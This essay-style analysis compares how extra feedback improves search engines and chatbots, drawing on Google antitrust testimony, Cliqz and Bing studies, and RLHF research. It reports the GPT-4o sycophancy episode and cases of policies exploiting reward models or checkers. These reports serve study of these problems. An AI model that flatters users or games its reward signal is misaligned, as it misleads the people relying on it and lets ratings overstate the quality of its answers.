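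OpenAI later trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, to be less sycophantic by scoring its answers for sycophancy and using the score as a reward. On prompts meant to provoke sycophancy, the rate of sycophantic answers fell from 14.5% to under 6%. Many users complained that GPT-5 was cold and asked for GPT-4o back. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days, then made GPT-5 warmer and reported that this hadn't increased sycophancy. A developer can reduce sycophancy if it measures it separately from approval, but it may have to disappoint some users.

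### What researchers could have foreseen in 2019

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI warned that using the same labelers to train and test a model was risky, because training rewarded the model for exploiting quirks in their judgment. OpenAI's researchers therefore knew, six years before the GPT-4o update, that high approval could be misleading. YouTube and Facebook had also learned to check one kind of user reaction against another. OpenAI's mistake in 2025 was partly a failure to apply these lessons.

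The older systems were less useful for predicting how personal the problem would become. Google told its raters to judge on behalf of other people, and the captioning volunteers had no personal stake in what a photograph showed. Chatbot users, however, rate answers about their own essays, arguments and marriages, and a fluent model can use details they have just given it to argue for their side.

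The people who are easiest to exploit, and so most likely to reward harmful answers, may be rare. A small panel of labelers could easily include none of them, but a widely used product can have many such users. If 2% of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025 had been this easy to exploit, 10 million people could have given harmful answers a thumbs-up.

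## What more feedback and larger models buy

More feedback and larger models both help a system predict human judgments. But more thumbs-up ratings would not have fixed the GPT-4o update, because they would have rewarded the same flattery. Search companies had been measuring the value of extra feedback for years before ChatGPT, and the antitrust case against Google made some of their figures public.

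### From a trillion examples to a billion

People in the US type nine times as many queries into Google each day as into all its rivals combined, and on phones, 19 times as many. In its 2024 opinion, the US District Court for the District of Columbia called this volume of queries and clicks "the essential raw material" for a search engine. Google disagrees in its *Key takeaways from the Search trial*, citing its engineers' testimony that many aspects of search quality need little or no click data.

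Google's older ranking signals mostly memorize. Navboost records which pages people clicked after each query. QBST learns which words should appear on a page that answers a query, such as "White House" for "1600 Pennsylvania Avenue". These signals learned from up to a trillion examples, while newer ones, such as DeepRank and RankEmbed, need about a billion. Eric Lehman, a former Google engineer, testified that the newer signals may be worse at memorizing facts but are very good at understanding language, so they can fill gaps in the click data. For example, they can match "vacuum cleaner for a small apartment with pets" to pages about vacuum cleaners, rather than apartments or pets, even if the data include no clicks on those pages.

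A trillion to a billion is a thousandfold reduction. In its 2025 opinion, the US District Court for the District of Columbia cites the same witness as saying that RankEmbed trains on a hundredth of the data that earlier ranking models used and gives better results. The exact reduction is uncertain but large either way. Much of it probably comes from BERT, which learned from public text before Google trained it on clicks.

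Clicks remained useful as language models improved. Google later added MUM, a larger language model that reached roughly human-level performance on some of its ranking measures, but kept Navboost and QBST alongside it. Navboost still does better on freshness, because old text doesn't show which pages people want now. The balance may keep shifting toward language models, since notes released by the U.S. Department of Justice describe Google as rethinking its search system "from the ground-up" around them.

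Nayak testified that each extra piece of data is worth less than the one before, but that the total value still rises "a little bit". Google also pays to store and process the data, so at some point it should stop adding more. In 2017 it cut Navboost's history from 18 months to 13. Those 13 months of data still equal more than 17 years of Bing's.

A small search engine may be on a much steeper part of the curve. Oard testified that an engine with very little data improves faster and faster at first as it gets more, and that its improvement slows only later. Search engines can also improve through better methods. On cross-examination before the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Oard agreed that Google had once had fewer queries than AltaVista, the leading search engine of the late 1990s. Google overtook AltaVista with PageRank and other new ideas when, as far as Oard knew,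 no search engine was collecting clicks.

### Google's experiment with less data

Fox, Google's expert witness, tried to measure how much of Google's lead over Bing came from having more data. Google made a frozen copy of its search engine and retrained six of its components on roughly as much user data as Bing had, about a twentieth of what Google had. The components were Navboost, QBST, Term Weighting, RankBrain, DeepRank and RankEmbedBERT. Google then ran a sample of mobile queries through the frozen copy and the retrained one, and human raters scored each version's top five results on IS4@5.

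Retraining on one-twentieth of the data lowered Google's score by 0.113 points, with a margin of error of 0.117, according to Oard's slides. Google's measured lead over Bing was 3.924 points, with a margin of 0.328. The drop was 2.9% of that lead, and Fox concluded that the difference in user data explained only that much of the gap. Because the margin of error is slightly larger than the drop, the result is compatible with no effect, but also with a loss of 0.23 points, or about 6% of the gap. The measured drop is about a quarter of the half point that Nayak associated with losing Wikipedia.

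Oard objected that the experiment left out a lot. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial Proceedings* (2023), he explained that the six components produce 11 of the signals used to rank ordinary web links, and that another 11 kept their full training. Fox estimated that the six components captured 82% of the effect of user data on the ranking of web links. Oard treated this as a rough estimate and thought the true figure might be anywhere from 70% to 85%.

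Raters also scored the whole page, including images, videos and maps, although the experiment was designed to change only the web links. Glue, a component that helps decide where those extra features appear, was not among the six. On a page with three such features above two web links, the links are in positions four and five, which have weights of 0.25 and 0.20 out of a total of 2.28, so they account for about 20% of the score. If having less data made both links 10 points worse, the page's score would fall by only about 2 points. Google has a version of the score that counts only web links, which would have avoided this problem.

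The effect of these objections can be roughly calculated.

| Assumption | Loss in IS points | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| As Fox measured it | 0.11 | 3% |
| The six components capture only 70% of the effect | 0.16 | 4% |
| The same, and web links make up only 20% of every page's score | 0.82 | 21% |
| The same, starting from the top of the margin of error | 1.67 | 42% |

The last two rows strongly favor Oard, because many pages have web links at or near the top. But the table doesn't correct Google's lead over Bing for "teaching to the test", which probably inflated it. If the true lead were half as large, every percentage would double. So Fox's 3% is probably too low, but user data would need a much larger effect than he measured to explain most of the gap through these components.

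Oard's other objections are harder to quantify. Fox's own results showed a statistically significant loss on rare queries, though its size is redacted in the public slides. An average over all queries can hide such a loss. The experiment didn't test freshness, because both copies were frozen and neither had the latest clicks. Google also uses clicks to decide which pages to keep in its index, and Oard had seen documents in which Google estimated that this selection halves the size of the index it needs. The experiment didn't rebuild the index, so it couldn't measure that benefit.

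One expert, Fox, worked with Google to run his test, but the other, Oard, had no access to the systems and could not repeat it. Oard suspected that doubling Bing's data would make a difference that users would notice, but he said he didn't know and that someone would have to run an experiment to find out.

The judge gave Fox's experiment little weight, partly because Google kept collecting and storing enormous amounts of user data and had not followed up on a result suggesting that it could manage with far less. That reason is weaker than it looks, because a company that answers billions of searches a day can sensibly pay for a very small improvement. His better argument was that Google's engineers had used the larger dataset for years to design the components. They look through queries with poor results to find out what is going wrong, and more queries give them more chances to spot a pattern.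 Retraining a finished component on less data can't show what they would have built without the rest.

### Rare queries at Cliqz and Bing

*How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a cleaner experiment on a much smaller search engine. Cliqz, a German company, agreed in April 2020 to rerun the same queries with different amounts of click data while keeping its index and algorithm the same. Research assistants and crowdworkers rated the top five results from one to seven without knowing which search engine had produced them.

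The researchers sorted the queries by popularity. People had entered queries in the top 0.2% an average of 72 times in the previous week, and those in the bottom 75% only once. For popular queries, quality stopped improving once Cliqz used about 20% of its data. For rare queries, it was still improving when Cliqz used all of it. Most of Cliqz's searches were for rare queries, with the two rarest groups making up 74% of the total.

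Cliqz often returned no results when it had too little data. The supplement to *How important are user-generated data for search result quality?* reports how many of the 493 queries that people rated returned an empty page.

| Share of Cliqz's click data | Queries with no results |
|---|---|
| 1% | 51% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 20% | 9% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 100% | 3% |

Google and Bing returned something for every one of these queries.

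The method exaggerates the loss on rare queries in one respect. To simulate having half the data, Cliqz halved the number of clicks recorded for each page and rounded down. A page with ten clicks kept five, but a page with one click dropped to zero. If Cliqz had lost half its users at random, about half of those single clicks would have survived. Other simplifications understate the loss. For example, Cliqz didn't retrain its algorithm on the smaller datasets, and retraining would probably have made the results worse. Klein and colleagues consider their estimates conservative for such reasons, but they don't discuss the rounding, so it is hard to say whether the estimates are too high or too low overall.

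In a second comparison, which doesn't depend on the rounding, raters found Cliqz's results about as good as Google's for popular queries but much worse for rare ones. That could also mean that Google's algorithm is especially good at rare queries. But together the two comparisons are good evidence that a shortage of clicks was part of Cliqz's problem. Klein and colleagues also cite a trial in China in which a smaller search engine lost access to the market leader's data, and clicks on its search suggestions fell by 4.6%.

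These results are compatible with Fox's. Fox estimated what Google would lose if it had only as much data as Bing, which still has a lot, while Cliqz had far less than either. If returns from additional data diminish, the same cut in data should hurt a small search engine much more than a large one.

Bing's logs give an estimate for a company in between. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2025) tracked queries that were new to Bing and measured how the click rate changed as more people searched for them. The click rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of searches, so going from 1,000 searches to 2,000 helps as much as going from a million to two million. The curve predicts that Bing's click rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8% if Bing had Google's data. The estimate needs strong assumptions, and Allcott and colleagues call it more speculative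 than the rest of their work. It fits the other evidence, since the gain could be small on average but larger on rare queries, but it shouldn't count for much on its own.

### A small model with feedback and a large one without

In the InstructGPT paper (2022), OpenAI's labelers preferred answers from a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on human feedback, to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and no such training. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts to collect or select example answers and about 33,000 to collect rankings for the reward model. Even for the largest version, reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

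GPT-3 had been trained to continue text, so it might respond to a question by adding more questions. Feedback trained the small model to answer, so the result doesn't mean that it had more knowledge than GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labelers preferred the one trained with feedback 85% of the time. This fell to 71% when the researchers put a few good examples in GPT-3's prompt, so the examples made up part of the difference without further training.

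In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained reward models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters on different amounts of data to measure the effects of size and data separately. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of both, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In OpenAI's summarization work, doubling the comparisons added 1.1 points and doubling the reward model's size added 1.8. If those trends continued, five more points of accuracy would take about 23 times as many comparisons or a reward model about seven times as large.

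The trend can't continue forever, because labelers' disagreements limit how accurate any reward model can be. Doubling the data also becomes expensive. Gaining another point or so of accuracy takes 10,000 more comparisons for a developer who has 10,000, but a million more for one who already has a million.

Bai and colleagues found that choosing better answers to compare could improve a policy without adding more comparisons. They started with about 44,000 comparisons of how helpful an early model's answers were. They later had crowdworkers compare answers from newer models, retraining both the reward model and the policy about once a week. To check that the benefit didn't come just from having more data, they trained one policy on the original comparisons alone and another on an equally large mixture of old and new ones. Crowdworkers preferred the second policy.

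The likely reason is that the old reward model was out of date. It had been trained mostly on mediocre answers, and more of them wouldn't have helped it distinguish good answers from very good ones. Similarly, another million clicks on popular queries would have done little to improve Cliqz's results for rare ones.

The effect of RLHF also depended on the size of the model being trained. Anthropic's smaller models did worse on many standard tests of language ability after RLHF, while those with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did as well or better. Developers who had tested RLHF only on 2019 models could reasonably have concluded that it made models more agreeable but less capable.

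### Where extra scale stopped helping

A more accurate reward model is only useful if it leads to a better policy, and later work found that much of the gain in accuracy does not carry over to the policy. In *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), Zhenyu Hou and colleagues found that more data, and more varied data, improved their reward models, but that larger reward models brought only modest gains in the trained policy. Sampling more answers per prompt during training helped at first and then quickly stopped helping. Larger policies gained less than smaller ones from the same reward model. Hou and colleagues concluded that RLHF uses extra computation less efficiently than pretraining does.

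The finding about larger policies has at least two possible explanations. A larger policy may start out better and have less left to learn, or its remaining mistakes may be too subtle for the reward model to detect. The second would be more worrying, since a developer would need better feedback to keep getting the same benefit from each new model.

*WorldPM* (2025), by Binghai Wang and colleagues working with Alibaba's Qwen team, covers a much larger range of data. They built about 15 million comparisons from votes on public forums instead of paying labelers, and used the comparisons to train reward models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The results depended on what the reward models had to judge.

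- On tests with deceptive answers, such as fluent answers containing mistakes, reward models improved steadily with more data and larger size.
- On questions with a correct answer, the benefit appeared mainly in the larger models.
- On tests of subjective preference, where the standard was the taste of a limited number of people or AI judges, neither more data nor larger models produced a clear trend.

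Wang and colleagues think style partly explains the last result. With more training, their models relied less on features such as length and formatting, which the judges in subjective tests often reward. A reward model could therefore get better at recognizing good answers without scoring higher on those tests. Disagreement between judges would also keep scores flat. Both explanations suggest that a larger reward model can't make up for an unclear standard.

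In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), Chris Yuhao Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI compared the effects of data quantity and quality. They gathered 40 million comparisons, had people check a small part carefully, and used language models guided by those checks to filter and correct the rest, which left 26 million. Their reward models had at most 8 billion parameters but beat much larger open models on seven benchmarks. In an earlier experiment with 16 million comparisons, training on about 290,000 carefully selected ones (1.8%) was enough to beat the best open reward models with 70 billion parameters. Adding unfiltered comparisons brought little improvement.

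These are benchmark results, and better benchmark scores don't reliably produce better policies. Still, they weaken the simplest argument for more data. eBay's star ratings, which were worth no more than shuffled ones, were an extreme earlier example. Similarly, in Aouad and colleagues' 2026 results, even a 500-fold increase in comparisons brought only a modest gain.

### Rewards that a program can check

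Since late 2024, developers have increasingly avoided the cost of human ratings wherever a program can check whether an answer is right. The program compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs tests on code. Nathan Lambert and colleagues named the method "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" when they used it to train Tülu 3, an open model, in November 2024.

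DeepSeek made the method famous in January 2025. It trained R1-Zero with rewards for correct answers and for following a required format, and used no human comparisons at that stage. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek avoided a learned reward model because it expected the policy to exploit one during long training, and because retraining one would have complicated the process.

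The finished R1 model also had to hold ordinary conversations, so DeepSeek used reward models fitted to human preferences. It used them only for the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in the last stage of reinforcement learning, because it found that the policy could start exploiting them if this part ran longer. DeepSeek could keep training against the answer checker for thousands of steps, and this contrast is one of the clearest signs of how differently the two kinds of reward respond to strong optimization.

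Checkable rewards have diminishing returns as well. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Devvrit Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU hours to study training with these rewards, mostly on mathematics. Performance followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then leveling off. The curve was regular enough to predict the result of a 100,000-GPU-hour run from its early part. With a learned reward, a developer also has to watch for over-optimization.

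A checker can still reward the wrong thing, as it did when Wen and colleagues used only the two easiest tests. Checking only the final answer can also give full marks to bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. But a developer can often fix a test by adding more cases, which is easier than getting thousands of labelers to change their minds.

With this shift, developers no longer depend on raters to judge every mathematical solution or program, where they were most likely to miss a technical error. Developers still need people, or models that imitate people, to judge tone, advice and writing. Sycophancy raises scores most in those areas, and the subjective tests in *WorldPM* suggest that larger reward models may help least there.

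### What the search curves can predict

Pretraining on text reduced the amount of feedback that both search and chat needed. Google's newer search signals use a hundredth or a thousandth of the examples that its older ones did, and InstructGPT needed only tens of thousands of prompts. Google's experience also suggests that clicks add little to pretraining. According to the US District Court for the District of Columbia, the company considered pretraining its Gemini models on click data but decided that the benefit wasn't worth the cost.

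However, the remaining needs differ greatly in size. A billion examples is still tens of thousands of times as many as InstructGPT's labelers supplied. A search engine has to learn which of countless pages suits each query, and some of those answers change every day. Most of InstructGPT's feedback taught a general way of responding, which the model could apply to questions no labeler had seen. A chatbot that has to keep up with the news looks it up, often through a search engine, so it benefits indirectly from those clicks.

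In search, rare cases gain most from more feedback. This is less certain in chat, because the chat studies mostly report averages for whole benchmarks and don't sort prompts by how unusual they are. There are reasons to expect the same pattern, though. Long prompts are rarely identical, so a chatbot can't rely on memorized reactions to the same request as Navboost can. Anthropic's weekly comparisons also helped with very good answers, which had been rare in its earlier data.

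If the pattern holds, collecting more feedback at random is a slow way to take advantage of it. If 20 of a dataset's 100,000 comparisons are about an obscure medical condition, a developer collecting at random would need about 5 million comparisons in total to get 1,000 about that condition. Collecting them directly would take only 980 more. Search companies can't easily do this with clicks, because they have to wait for someone to type the query, but a chatbot developer can write the prompts and pay a specialist to judge the answers.

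The search evidence is least useful for predicting what happens under stronger optimization. Fox's retrained components could only reorder existing pages, Cliqz didn't retrain anything, and the Bing estimate concerns how often people clicked. None of these studies had a policy generate millions of outputs to maximize a score. A curve of accuracy leveling off with more data therefore can't show where quality will peak when a policy is trained against the resulting model, which is what Gao and colleagues' formulas describe.

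For chat, Bai and colleagues divided their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model and used the other to check it. At first both scores rose. Later the score from the training reward model kept rising while the score from the other fell behind, which meant the policy was exploiting errors specific to the model it trained against. Larger reward models were more robust to this. But the test can't detect errors that both reward models share, and a blind spot shared by labelers would affect both halves of the data.

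More data of the same kind wouldn't remove such errors either. Ten times as many ratings of ordinary captions would probably have made the captioning estimator more accurate on them, but would have taught it nothing about empty captions.
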